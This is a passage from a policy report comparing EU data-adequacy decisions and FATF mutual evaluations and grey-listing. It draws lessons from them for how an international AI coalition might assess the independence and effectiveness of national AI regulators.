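In 2000 the Commission found that American companies protected European data adequately if they publicly committed to a set of principles called Safe Harbor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, could act against companies that broke this commitment. The principles did not bind the US government. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, the Austrian law student Max Schrems complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook, whose European headquarters were in Ireland. The authority refused to investigate because the Commission had already found the arrangement adequate, and an Irish court referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

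The Court annulled Safe Harbor on 6 October 2015, in the judgment known as Schrems I, without needing to decide whether American law was good enough. As the Article 29 Working Party noted, the Court criticised the Commission's decision for containing no finding on whether the US had rules to limit the state's interference with people's data. The Commission had therefore not examined the part of the system where the problem lay. The Court also held that national data protection authorities must be free to examine complaints about a country that the Commission has approved, although only the Court can annul the approval.

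The replacement, Privacy Shield, came in 2016. This time the Commission did examine surveillance law, and the US created an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about its intelligence services. The Commission reviewed the arrangement every year from 2017 to 2019 and found it adequate each time. The Court struck it down in Schrems II in July 2020, finding that American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not sufficiently independent and could not give binding orders to the intelligence services.

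The ombudsperson resembled the copied institutions that Pritchett and colleagues describe. It had an official, a procedure and a channel for complaints, but no power to make an intelligence agency stop. In three annual reviews, the Commission did not treat this as a reason to withdraw its approval. The Court reached the opposite conclusion from largely public information, so the Commission's mistake probably came more from its judgement and incentives than from missing facts.

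### The third framework and the Latombe case

The third attempt is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the Commission approved in July 2023. President Biden had signed an executive order in October 2022 that limited electronic surveillance to listed objectives and to what was necessary and proportionate. The order also led to a Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the intelligence agencies. That dealt with the ombudsperson's most obvious weakness. On the commercial side, companies still sign up voluntarily and the FTC still enforces their promises.

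In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), noyb, the privacy group founded by Schrems, called the framework largely a copy of the earlier deals. It objected that the review court is part of the executive and that its independence rests on an order that any president can change. In a non-binding resolution of May 2023, the European Parliament had also urged the Commission not to adopt the framework.

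Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the decision directly at the General Court, the EU's lower court. EU Law Analysis (2025) explains that he therefore had to show that the decision affected him directly, as well as that it was wrong. Schrems did not have to show this because his cases came through an Irish court. The General Court left open whether Latombe had standing and dismissed the case on its merits on 3 September 2025, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* reports.

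The General Court's main reasons appear in *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), which lists the points he disputes. The court was satisfied with the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges. It held that sufficient safeguards in the founding text were enough to establish the review court's independence, whatever the text's formal nature. It accepted that US agencies may collect data in bulk without prior authorisation, provided judicial review is possible afterwards. It also did not object to the president's power to secretly update the list of objectives for bulk collection.

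Latombe's second ground of appeal is the most relevant one for judging a regulator. A president can revoke a safeguard in an executive order alone, whereas removing one from a statute normally requires a vote of the legislature. Two regulators could therefore have identical written guarantees but very different prospects of keeping them. The General Court's approach would give an assessor little reason to treat them differently.

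In an annulment case, the court asks whether the decision was lawful when the Commission adopted it. The National Law Review observed that the September 2025 judgment appeared to rest on American law and government activity as of July 2023 and did not mention later events. In January 2025, the Trump administration had removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog that the framework gives a role in checking the complaints system, and the board had lost its quorum. The judgment established that the Commission was entitled to approve the US in 2023, but it was up to the Commission to determine, through its own monitoring, whether the US still deserved approval.

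Latombe's appeal, case C-703/25 P, was still pending in mid-November 2026. The United States and Ireland are parties alongside the Commission, and the court has allowed Microsoft to intervene on the Commission's side, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026).

### When a regulator loses its independence

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court overturned a 1935 precedent and decided in Trump v. Slaughter that the president must be able to remove the FTC's commissioners at will. A month later the EDPB's chair reminded the European Commission in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026) that its 2023 adequacy decision had expressly relied on the FTC's independence, specifically the rule that a president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Talus asked the Commission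 to assess whether the decision could still function. noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the decision and called on the Commission to withdraw it.

Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported the views of officials from both sides at a November conference. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, saw no practical effect from the ruling, since the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and few complaints reach it. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the assessment was still under way, and that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data. Propp and Swire (2026) argue that the framework's redress mechanism for government surveillance survives the ruling.

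Greenstein has a point about practice, since the FTC has the same staff and powers as before and a president might never interfere in a privacy case. But the European Commission held Korea to a stricter standard. Before 2020 the Korean interior ministry could also enforce privacy law, and the EU did not accept it because it was not independent of the government. The FTC's position is now closer to that ministry's than to the PIPC's. The Commission could perhaps justify the difference by citing the FTC's long enforcement record or the arbitration that companies in the framework must offer. As of November it had published no such reasoning.

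The episode also shows that a regime can change suddenly without any new statute. An AI coalition could prepare for this by listing, in each decision to admit a state, the facts the decision depends on, such as who can dismiss the head of the AI regulator. If one of these facts changed, the coalition would have to reassess within a fixed time. The Commission's 2023 decision came close to including such a list, but Article 45 sets no deadline for responding when a listed fact changes.

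### The newest decisions

The United Kingdom is the main example of a decision with an end date. When it left the EU, its law was nearly identical to the GDPR, but the Commission was concerned that it would diverge later, so the UK's decisions of June 2021 were set to expire after four years. The Commission extended them by six months while the UK finished reforming its data law, and renewed them in December 2025 until December 2031. An expiry date means the Commission has to make a fresh finding to keep data flowing, whereas Korea's decision has no time limit and stays in force unless the Commission acts to end it. Officials who want to avoid a quarrel will find it much easier to let an open-ended decision continue than to revoke it.

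In January 2026 the Commission and Brazil recognised each other's data protection as adequate. Brazil's data protection authority began inside the president's office and became a separate body in 2022, so there too the regulator gained independence before the EU approved the country. Talks with Kenya are advancing, and the European Commission (2026) describes the planned arrangement as the first of its kind with an African country.

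### Trade and politics

Critics have long complained that adequacy follows trade and politics more than the quality of protection. The Commission is fairly open about considering trade and politics when it chooses countries. Its 2017 strategy listed commercial ties, the volume of data flows, a country's pioneering role in privacy and the overall political relationship as reasons to open talks. Japan and South Korea came first as key trading partners, and Lewis Silkin notes that the aims included easier trade as well as convergence towards EU standards. The Commission's announcements usually mention the value of the trade, such as nearly €90 billion a year with Korea in 2021 and more than €150 billion in 2026.

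When the European Commission announced the results of its Korean review, Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, said that strong data protection and open trade "are not competing objectives" and reinforce each other, because people and businesses share data more readily when they trust that it is protected. Korea's experience partly supports this. The prospect of easier trade helped make reform worthwhile, and the Commission withheld its approval until the regulator had real powers.

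The American decisions are better evidence for the critics. The Commission has approved the US three times, and the Court annulled the first two approvals. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the current framework in November 2026, and withdrawing it would disrupt all of them. A mistaken approval causes the Commission few problems until a court annuls it, whereas a refusal brings immediate complaints from companies and from Washington. This probably makes the Commission more lenient towards the partners that matter most. An AI coalition would face the same pressure if the applicant made essential chips or had a leading AI company.

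Foreign governments also object that the Commission measures their law and practice against the EU's written standard rather than against what member states do. Member states remain responsible for their own national security, and some run large surveillance programmes that no adequacy decision examines. A coalition would be open to the same objection if its founders did not apply the test to their own regulators. Assessing the founders first would also show whether the test was workable.

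### Practice, and who reviews the assessor

The EU's test formally gives practice as much weight as law, but before approval the Commission relies mostly on legal texts and government assurances. Enforcement records start to count only at the reviews, which consist largely of questions, consultations and meetings. For the first review of the US framework, in 2024, the Commission took input from civil society, trade associations, regulators and the public, and then met its American counterparts, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. It concluded that US authorities had put the elements of the framework in place, which is a finding more about structure than results. Surveillance is secret, so better evidence was hard to get. Much of what matters in frontier AI is also secret, and a coalition that relied on questionnaires and visits to the regulator would probably learn about as little. To learn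 more, it would have to insist on something like the random checks recommended to Korea, and do so before admission, while the applicant still had a reason to agree.

The EDPB and the Parliament can object to the Commission's adequacy decisions but cannot overrule them. The Court of Justice can annul them, and it had no trade relationship to protect, which gives the EU an unusually strong way to correct the Commission. The decisive challenges came from one person's complaints, which could reach the Court because EU law gives individuals rights over their data and lets national courts refer such cases.

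An AI coalition would have no obvious counterpart to the individuals who can challenge EU adequacy decisions. Most of the people put at risk by AI oversight that exists only on paper have no part in the decision to admit a state, and no treaty gives them a right to contest it. The coalition could let an independent panel reopen a decision when any member, national AI regulator or whistleblower brings a case. Governments might resist a panel that could embarrass an ally, and the panel would need access to confidential evidence that the Court of Justice could largely do without.

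The slow pace of review would be a harder problem. Safe Harbor stood for fifteen years before the Court annulled it, and Privacy Shield for four. The third framework is more than three years old, and the main challenge to it is unresolved. When the Court ends an adequacy decision, European companies can at least stop sending new data. A coalition that had given a state a copy of a model's weights could not get it back, so an independent review would be much more useful before the transfer than after it.

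## FATF mutual evaluations

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), created by the G7 countries in 1989, sets the international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Its 40 members are 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to most of the rest of the world. FATF publishes a detailed report on each country, and a bad report can put the country on the grey list, which banks and investors watch. FATF is not based on a treaty and cannot fine governments.

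The European Commission assesses foreign privacy regimes itself, whereas FATF leaves the grading to officials from other governments.

### Separate grades for laws and results

Under FATF's standards, the 40 Recommendations, governments should, for instance, make money laundering a crime, require banks to check who their customers are, and give supervisors enough powers. For each Recommendation, assessors rate a country's technical compliance, meaning whether the required laws, powers and institutions exist. The rating is "compliant" if there are no shortcomings, "largely compliant" if they are minor, "partially compliant" if they are moderate, and "non-compliant" if they are major.

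Assessors rate effectiveness against 11 Immediate Outcomes, which describe what the system should achieve. One is that the authorities investigate money laundering, prosecute offenders and punish them in a way that deters others. Another is that they confiscate the proceeds of crime. Assessors grade each outcome high, substantial, moderate or low. A "moderate" grade is worse than it sounds, because FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* (2026) defines it as meaning that a country achieves the outcome only to some extent and needs major improvements.

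The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026) calls the technical compliance assessment a largely paper-based exercise. Assessing effectiveness takes judgement, because assessors have to decide how far a country achieves an outcome instead of checking requirements off a list. FATF introduced separate grades for the two in 2013. Before that, one rating per Recommendation was supposed to cover both the text of the law and its use, so a reader could not easily tell which had lowered a country's rating.

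### What assessors ask about a supervisor

Immediate Outcome 3 is closest to what a coalition would want to know about an AI regulator. It covers the supervisors of banks, other financial firms and businesses that deal in virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies. A country achieves it if supervisors check these firms properly and the firms apply the rules and report suspicious transactions.

Assessors first ask whether licensing keeps criminals from owning a bank, and whether the authorities notice firms that operate without a licence. Then they ask how well supervisors know which firms carry the most risk, and whether those firms get the most thorough inspections. They look at whether firms understand their duties, what happens after a breach, and whether the penalties are heavy enough to deter. They also ask supervisors to show that their work has changed how firms behave, which is probably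 the hardest thing to prove.

To answer these questions, assessors ask for the number and size of firms, how many licences the authorities refused or withdrew, how many inspections they made of firms at each risk level, what breaches they found, and what warnings and fines they issued. Assessors also ask for examples of sanctions that improved a firm's compliance.

Even a rich and well-run state may not have all of this. FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) found that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises most of the financial sector, understood each sector's risks well. But it didn't rate the risk remaining at each firm, so it could not plan its inspections around such ratings. Most of its supervision consisted of checks on firms' controls, and Singapore kept no complete statistics on what these checks covered or found. Relying on case studies from Singapore, the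 assessors concluded that the checks were reasonably effective. They also found that Singapore's supervisors seldom imposed sanctions. Singapore still received a "substantial" rating for this outcome.

An AI coalition should be wary of relying on case studies chosen by the applicant, because almost any regulator can produce a few impressive ones. Assessors could instead pick files at random from a full list of the regulator's reviews, and record the lack of such a list as a finding.

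Belgium got only a "moderate" for the same outcome. FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) reports that Belgium had not assigned any authority to license and supervise virtual asset firms, although the sector was very high-risk. Financial supervisors made very limited use of administrative sanctions, and when they imposed one, they rarely published the decision, or published it without the firm's name.

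### From self-assessment to plenary

An evaluation takes more than a year and begins with a cut-off date for the standards that apply. A country whose report is due at a February plenary, the meeting of all members, is assessed against the standards in force on 1 November two calendar years earlier (FATF, 2024). For Singapore, that date was 1 November 2024.

The country first sets out how its laws meet the Recommendations and later sends statistics and cases for each outcome. The assessors review the legal material, draft their findings and decide which risks to concentrate on during the visit. They should have few legal questions left by the time they arrive.

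FATF's assessors were in Singapore from 1 to 18 July 2025. During these visits, assessors interview both officials and people from private firms, so they can compare a supervisor's account with that of the firms it supervises. The report describes the country as it was on the last day of the visit, so a government has good reason to pass missing laws shortly before the assessors come. This is less rewarding because FATF grades laws and results separately. A new statute can improve the legal grade at once, but the grade for results can't improve until there are cases. Singapore had recently changed its law to make money laundering easier to prosecute, but FATF's *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026) notes that the impact of the changes was not yet established.

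The Singapore team consisted of six officials, from Australia's home affairs department, China's central bank, India's revenue department, Indonesia's financial intelligence agency, New Zealand's justice ministry and the British Treasury. Staff of FATF and its Asia-Pacific regional body supported them, and reviewers from the World Bank, Finland and Israel read the report. Rivalry between China, India and the Western countries evidently did not prevent them from assessing Singapore together. They would find it harder to agree on frontier AI, where their own countries compete and the evidence includes trade secrets.

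After the visit, the assessors send drafts to the country for comment. FATF members then discuss the report at a plenary and decide by consensus whether to adopt it. FATF adopted the Singapore report in February 2026 and published it in May, about eighteen months after the cut-off date. Between adoption and publication, FATF also reviews reports for quality and consistency with other reports. It adopted the reports on Belgium and Malaysia in October 2025 but held them until December for this review (FATF 2025).

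Officials who grade a country know that its officials may one day grade theirs, which could make them lenient. The later reviews are meant to correct for this. The results so far don't look especially lenient, since Austria and Belgium, both founding members of FATF, did worst on effectiveness among the first seven countries in the current round. Neither is a great power, though, and a team might find it harder to be frank about a country its own government depends on.

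Every country then enters one of three forms of monitoring. Mothership (2026) ranks them from best to worst as regular follow-up, enhanced follow-up and review by FATF's International Co-operation Review Group, which can lead to grey-listing. Singapore moved from enhanced to regular follow-up in 2026.

### What the current round changed

FATF began its fifth round of evaluations in 2024, after its own figures had shown how far results lagged behind laws. Trager and colleagues cited a figure of 76% for technical compliance, and the FATF report it came from put effectiveness at 21%, according to CoinGeek. A&O Shearman's *Financial Action Task Force Publishes Report on Effectiveness* adds that countries struggled in particular to make company ownership transparent and to prosecute money laundering, and that FATF's report led to the changes in the new round.

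Evaluations now come every six years. In earlier rounds the cycle lasted ten years on average, according to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* (2022). Assessors now concentrate more on the areas where a country's risks are highest, because countries can more easily start investigations and win convictions in low-risk ones. They re-examine a country's compliance with a Recommendation only if the country has changed its rules or FATF has changed the standard. Otherwise they carry over the old rating.

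Each country that needs to improve in key areas now gets a list of Key Recommended Actions to complete within three years. According to FATF (2022), a country that fails to do so automatically faces a range of measures, and FATF may raise its concerns publicly. Singapore's list includes checking the accuracy of its company ownership registers and pursuing complex, high-value money laundering cases. Some items are easy to verify, but others, such as improving supervisors' "coverage and intensity", leave room for argument at the deadline about whether they have been completed.

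A rating can also fall because the standard has become stricter. After Singapore's 2016 evaluation, FATF raised the country's rating on the ownership of trusts and similar arrangements from partially compliant to compliant, and its rating on the ownership of companies from partially to largely compliant. In 2026 both were back at partially compliant. FATF had tightened both Recommendations in the meantime, so the lower ratings do not necessarily mean that Singapore's rules had weakened. An AI coalition that tightened its standard but let old ratings stand would soon have members that had passed very different tests.

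### Seven countries under the new rules

By 26 May 2026, FATF had listed ratings for seven countries in the new round. The table shows the rating counts, with the strongest legal scores first.

| Country | Recommendations rated compliant or largely compliant (of 40) | Outcomes rated high or substantial (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
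| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |

Austria and Latvia have the same score for law, but Latvia did well on ten outcomes and Austria on three. Seven countries are too few for firm conclusions, and the teams may not have been equally strict, because the Council of Europe's regional body assessed Latvia and Serbia. Still, an assessor could have learned very little about the right-hand column from the middle one.

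FATF rated Malaysia compliant or largely compliant on every Recommendation, with full compliance for its money laundering offence and the powers and duties of its investigators. But FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) reports serious difficulty in turning investigations into prosecutions and convictions, and rates Malaysia's effectiveness in this area as moderate. Part of the reason was 1MDB, a state investment fund from which billions had been stolen. The case showed that Malaysia could handle a large and politically explosive investigation, but it also took up capacity needed for other cases. Malaysia recovered about €8 billion in the review period, most of it connected with 1MDB, so an assessor who saw only the total might have concluded that Malaysia routinely recovered large sums.

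Singapore has the same gap between its money laundering offence, which was rated compliant, and its enforcement, which was rated moderate. The authorities opened more than 11,000 money laundering investigations in five years and won convictions in 82% of cases. More than 80% of the investigations began with complaints from victims of online fraud, and most sanctions fell on low-level "money mules", who let criminals pass money through their accounts. The police opened far fewer investigations into corruption, tax crime and laundering through trade, although these were also high risks.

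Malaysia and Singapore were the only two of the seven with a fully compliant money laundering offence. Italy, Latvia and Serbia had minor flaws in theirs and were rated "substantial" for investigating and prosecuting money laundering.

Belgium did poorly on both counts. ACAMS's *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025) quotes FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, as calling for more action "to put policies into practice". The assessors blamed a persistent shortage of money and staff. Because of it, Belgium chose money laundering cases by how profitable they were to investigate, which favoured cases with easily seized assets over complex ones. Inspectors also visited few non-financial businesses, even though many of those they visited were breaking the rules. Rich states, too, can lack the capacity to enforce their laws. A rich applicant to an AI coalition might sincerely want to supervise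 its developers and still not pay for enough people to do it.

None of the 77 effectiveness ratings so far is "low", and 34 are "moderate". Moderate is therefore a very broad grade, covering both Singapore's prosecutions and Belgium's. Much of the useful information is in the text accompanying the ratings, and a coalition that admitted states by counting grades would miss it.

### How a country becomes a member

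FATF admits few countries. A candidate must be important to the international financial system, which FATF judges partly by the size of the country's economy and financial sector. The candidate should also take an active part in its regional body, and a minister must commit the country to the FATF standards and to a mutual evaluation. The country then attends as an observer, and the members admit it only if they find the result of its evaluation satisfactory.

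An evaluation can count as satisfactory without good grades throughout. India joined in 2010 with gaps in its system and an action plan to close them. FATF kept Indonesia on its public lists of problem jurisdictions until 2015. Indonesia became an observer in 2018, and assessors visited in 2022. The plenary adopted their report in February 2023. The report praised Indonesia's understanding of its risks and its use of financial intelligence, but called for major improvements in recovering criminal assets, in supervision and in sanctions. Indonesia became FATF's 40th member in October 2023.

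Indonesia was the last G20 country outside FATF, which surely helped its admission. The members had reason to want a large economy inside, where they could expect more influence over it. But they evaluated Indonesia first and published the findings, so anyone can see what they accepted. By July 2025, an Indonesian official was one of the six assessors in Singapore.

Suspension, like entry, does not depend on grades alone. FATF suspended Russia in February 2023 because of its war against Ukraine, not because of a poor evaluation, and the suspension was still in force at the October 2025 plenary. An AI coalition would probably also want to be able to exclude a state that ran its oversight well but attacked its neighbours. It should keep that decision separate from the assessment, or the ratings will come to look like judgments about which states are friends.

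### Posing as customers

All of FATF's evidence comes from people who know they are being assessed. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman instead ran one of the largest field experiments in international relations, which they describe in *Global Shell Games* (2014).

Shell companies have no real business of their own and can hold money or property for someone who wants to stay hidden. International standards require the firms that set up and sell these companies to establish who their customer really is. Researchers posing as consultants sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries, asking to set up a company while keeping their identity confidential. A firm that followed the standards would ask for certified identity documents.

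The researchers varied the emails at random to measure what made firms stricter or laxer. In the basic version, the customer came from a small, rich country with little corruption. Other customers came from countries with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement, or had a profile that should have raised fears of terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

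Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering extra money made them markedly less likely to ask for certified documents. However, firms replied less often to the customer who looked like a terrorist financier.

Contrary to what most people expected, firms in tax havens followed the standards significantly more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, and firms in developing countries also did better than those in rich ones. Leaving out law firms, it was easier to get an untraceable company from a provider in the United States than in any other country except Kenya. A plausible explanation is that FATF and the rich countries had spent years threatening small financial centres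 with listing, and nobody had been able to threaten the United States.

FATF's ratings of the United States were consistent with the email results. The researchers sent their emails before FATF began to rate effectiveness, but FATF had already rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership in 2006. It did so again in 2016, and also rated the corresponding effectiveness outcome low. The reputation of tax havens, not FATF's ratings, had misled people. The ratings did little to change American law, however. Congress did not require companies to report their owners until 2021. FATF raised the technical rating in 2024, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from this requirement.

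The experiment was also limited because the researchers did not complete the purchases. A firm that asked for no documents in its first reply might have asked for a passport later. Many firms never answered, and it is hard to tell whether they were being cautious or had overlooked the email. But the experiment used the same method in 182 countries to measure how firms treat suspicious customers, which is what the rules are supposed to change.

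An AI coalition could do something similar quite cheaply. People posing as customers could ask cloud companies in the applicant's territory to rent them enough chips for a training run above the legal threshold, and see which companies asked for a licence. Unlike an inspection, this would not require access to a developer's laboratory. It would not show whether a regulator can judge a safety evaluation. The closest equivalent for that might be to give the regulator a test report with deliberate errors and see whether its staff found them, though this would need the agreement of someone senior in the applicant's government.

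### Activity or crime

Ronald Pol, a researcher on money laundering policy, has argued that what FATF calls outcomes are mostly grades for activities, such as supervising, investigating and confiscating. A country could do all of these diligently without noticeably reducing drug trafficking or fraud. In a 2020 article, Pol estimated that the whole anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs far more than it recovers. In *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018), Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday found that evaluations made little systematic use of statistics, so it was difficult to tell whether the policies worked at all.

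The usual reply is that nobody knows how much money criminals launder. Estimates differ widely, and a country's figure can rise because its police get better at finding cases. If FATF graded countries on the amount of crime, it would punish honest ones and those with dangerous neighbours. These are good reasons not to grade crime directly, but Pol's point still holds, because activity with no proven effect on crime is weak evidence that a system works. Pol's own percentage is not a reliable measure of failure either, because it depends on the same rough estimates of criminal money.

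FATF has a better defence in its recent reports, where the assessors did not simply reward activity. Singapore received only a moderate rating for its 11,000 investigations because so few of them concerned its other serious risks, and the assessors criticised Belgium for choosing cases that were easy to profit from. In both countries, they compared the authorities' work with the risks. That comparison depends on a sound account of the risks, and the assessed country writes the first version of that account.

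A coalition assessing AI oversight would also have to grade activity, and it could use the same comparison. Suppose a regulator reviewed thirty models from small companies in a year but had never tested the most capable model of the country's leading developer. Under the standard that FATF applied to Singapore's police, it would deserve a moderate rating at best. The coalition should also draw up its own list of the applicant's most dangerous models and largest data centres before reading the applicant's list.

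## FATF grey-listing and what it does to a country

A country that does badly in a mutual evaluation first has a year to fix the worst gaps. FATF puts it on the grey list, its public list of countries under increased monitoring, only if it fails to do so.

### From a bad report to a listing

FATF decides which countries to refer to its International Co-operation Review Group mainly by counting weak ratings. Under its October 2024 procedures, which it amended again in June 2026, FATF refers a country with 15 or more Recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant. Three such ratings are enough if they fall among six basic Recommendations, which cover the offences of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions against terrorists, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions. FATF also refers a country for poor results if it rates nine or more of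 the 11 outcomes moderate or low, with at least two low, or if it rates six or more low.

The line between "moderate" and "low" can therefore decide whether a country is referred. Belgium had exactly nine weak outcomes in its 2025 report, but all nine were moderate, so its results did not trigger a referral. They would have if two of the nine had been graded low. An AI coalition that used fixed counts should expect applicants to argue hardest over grades close to such a line.

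Any member of FATF or of a regional body can also nominate a country for review based on direct and specific knowledge, for example that the country has weakened its laws since its evaluation. FATF reviews countries that take no part in its network or withhold their evaluation reports, since otherwise a government could avoid a bad grade by keeping the assessors out.

The observation period normally lasts 12 months. If a regional panel of experts, the Joint Group, finds that the country has largely completed the actions required in its report, the process ends and the country is not grey-listed. If not, the group consults the country and draws up an action plan with a deadline for each item. FATF asks for a high-level political commitment to the plan and publishes the country's name once the plenary has adopted the plan.

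Every government on the grey list has promised to reform. If a government refuses to commit to reforms, or misses most of its deadlines, FATF can call on members to apply extra checks to business with the country, and later to take countermeasures such as closing the foreign branches of its banks. Outsiders call the list of these countries the black list.

To leave the grey list, a country must complete its plan and then receive a visit from at least five people who have followed its case. They normally stay two days and meet officials, private firms and a minister to confirm that the reforms are working and that the government intends to continue them. FATF's assessors spent 18 days in Singapore, so a two-day visit can confirm earlier findings but is too short for a full assessment. The Joint Group does most of the judging earlier, at the meetings it holds with each country three times a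 year.

The plenary decides by consensus. Once a Joint Group has agreed on a proposal, the plenary can change it only by consensus, so it is hard for a country's allies to rescue that country at the last minute. But public statements need consensus too, so a determined member could probably still delay one.

### Which countries FATF now reviews first

Meeting the referral criteria no longer means that FATF will actively review a country. FATF (2024) announced that it would prioritize its own members, countries on the World Bank's high-income list (unless they have two banks or fewer), and countries with a financial sector of more than $10 billion, up from $5 billion. Countries outside these groups wait in a pool and work with their regional body, although FATF can still review them if members raise concerns.

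FATF made the change to relieve the least developed countries and to concentrate on places that matter more to the world's financial system. It expected the number of low-capacity countries on the list to fall by half in the new round. But the announcement and the procedures treat least developed countries above the $10 billion line differently. The announcement said FATF would not give such a country priority unless members agreed that it posed a significant risk. The October 2024 procedures require members to agree that it does *not* pose one before it can go into the pool. Because FATF decides by consensus, this difference could determine the outcome when members disagree.

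Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, wanted FATF to go further. In RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), he called for higher standards for the international financial centres that illicit money passes through. It is too early to tell whether FATF's forecast was right, because the new criteria apply to the round of evaluations that began in 2024, and the countries on the list in late 2026 were listed under the previous round.

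### The list after October 2026

On 30 October 2026 FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its grey list and added no new jurisdictions. That left 18 of the 22 jurisdictions named in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026): Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, the British Virgin Islands and Yemen. The black list still consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

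FATF also warned Vietnam that it would consider next steps if the country made no tangible progress by the following plenary, according to a summary by the Finnish financial regulator (Finanssivalvonta, *International cooperation*, 2026). 品傳媒 reported that all ten items in Vietnam's plan had been overdue since May 2025 (*FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國*, 2026).

Some countries stay on the list for reasons that more pressure would not remove. Haiti made its commitment in June 2021, and all its deadlines have passed, though FATF (2026) acknowledges that it has made progress during a social, economic and security crisis. Syria and Yemen have been under monitoring since 2010. FATF found in 2014 that both had substantially completed their plans on paper, but its experts could not safely visit to check. FATF strictly applies its rule that no country leaves without an inspection, so both have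 stayed on the list for more than a decade, partly because of wars. A coalition that insisted on inspections would need an interim status for such cases.

### South Africa, 2019 to 2025

South Africa is a member of FATF and has the most industrialised economy in Africa. Assessors visited in October and November 2019, but the pandemic slowed the process and their report came out in October 2021. It rated the country partially compliant or non-compliant on 20 of the 40 Recommendations, then the threshold for referral, and weak on all 11 outcomes.

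The observation period ran until October 2022. Parliament hurried through two amending acts, one of which changed several statutes, and the president signed them in late December. FATF still put South Africa on the grey list on 24 February 2023. The new laws had closed many of the legal gaps, but they were too recent for anyone to have used them much.

The action plan had 22 items. By February 2025 South Africa had addressed 20 of them. The other two required a sustained increase, in practice, in investigations and prosecutions, one for complex money laundering and one for terrorist financing. FATF found the plan substantially complete in June, its experts visited at the end of July, and the plenary removed South Africa from the grey list on 24 October 2025. FATF said South Africa had finished the plan on time and that they would keep working together to sustain the improvements.

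South Africa passed its main laws within about 15 months of the report's publication, but it took almost three more years to show that it was using them. It left the grey list six years after the assessors' visit. An AI coalition could not wait that long for proof of enforcement.

### What a listing costs

The harm to a grey-listed country comes from what other governments and banks do with the list. FATF itself does not ask anyone to punish the country or apply extra checks, and it warns that its standards do not envisage banks cutting off whole classes of customers.

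Governments differ in how they treat grey-listed countries. The European Commission takes the grey list into account when it compiles its own list of high-risk countries, and banks, lawyers and accountants in the EU must apply extra checks to transactions involving countries on the EU list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU revises high-risk countries list, adding Iraq while removing Algeria* (2026). Britain used to require such checks for grey-listed countries too, but since 30 June 2026 the automatic requirement has covered only the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). In the United States, the Treasury's financial crime unit only tells institutions to consider FATF's position when they review their own policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

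The economic effect of a listing is hard to measure because listed countries already differ from the rest. A country with weak courts and a corruption scandal may lose investment whether or not FATF names it. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold tried to account for this in an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), using data on 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. They used machine learning to select, from a long list, the variables that best predicted either a listing or capital flows, and then held these constant. They estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the grey list. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9%, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%. They estimated each figure separately, so the three do not add up to the total.

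The estimate is very large. Many developing countries receive only about 3% of GDP in direct investment a year, so a typical country would lose most of that investment. The method also corrects only for measured differences, so if a political crisis both frightened investors and led to a bad evaluation, part of its effect could show up as an effect of the listing.

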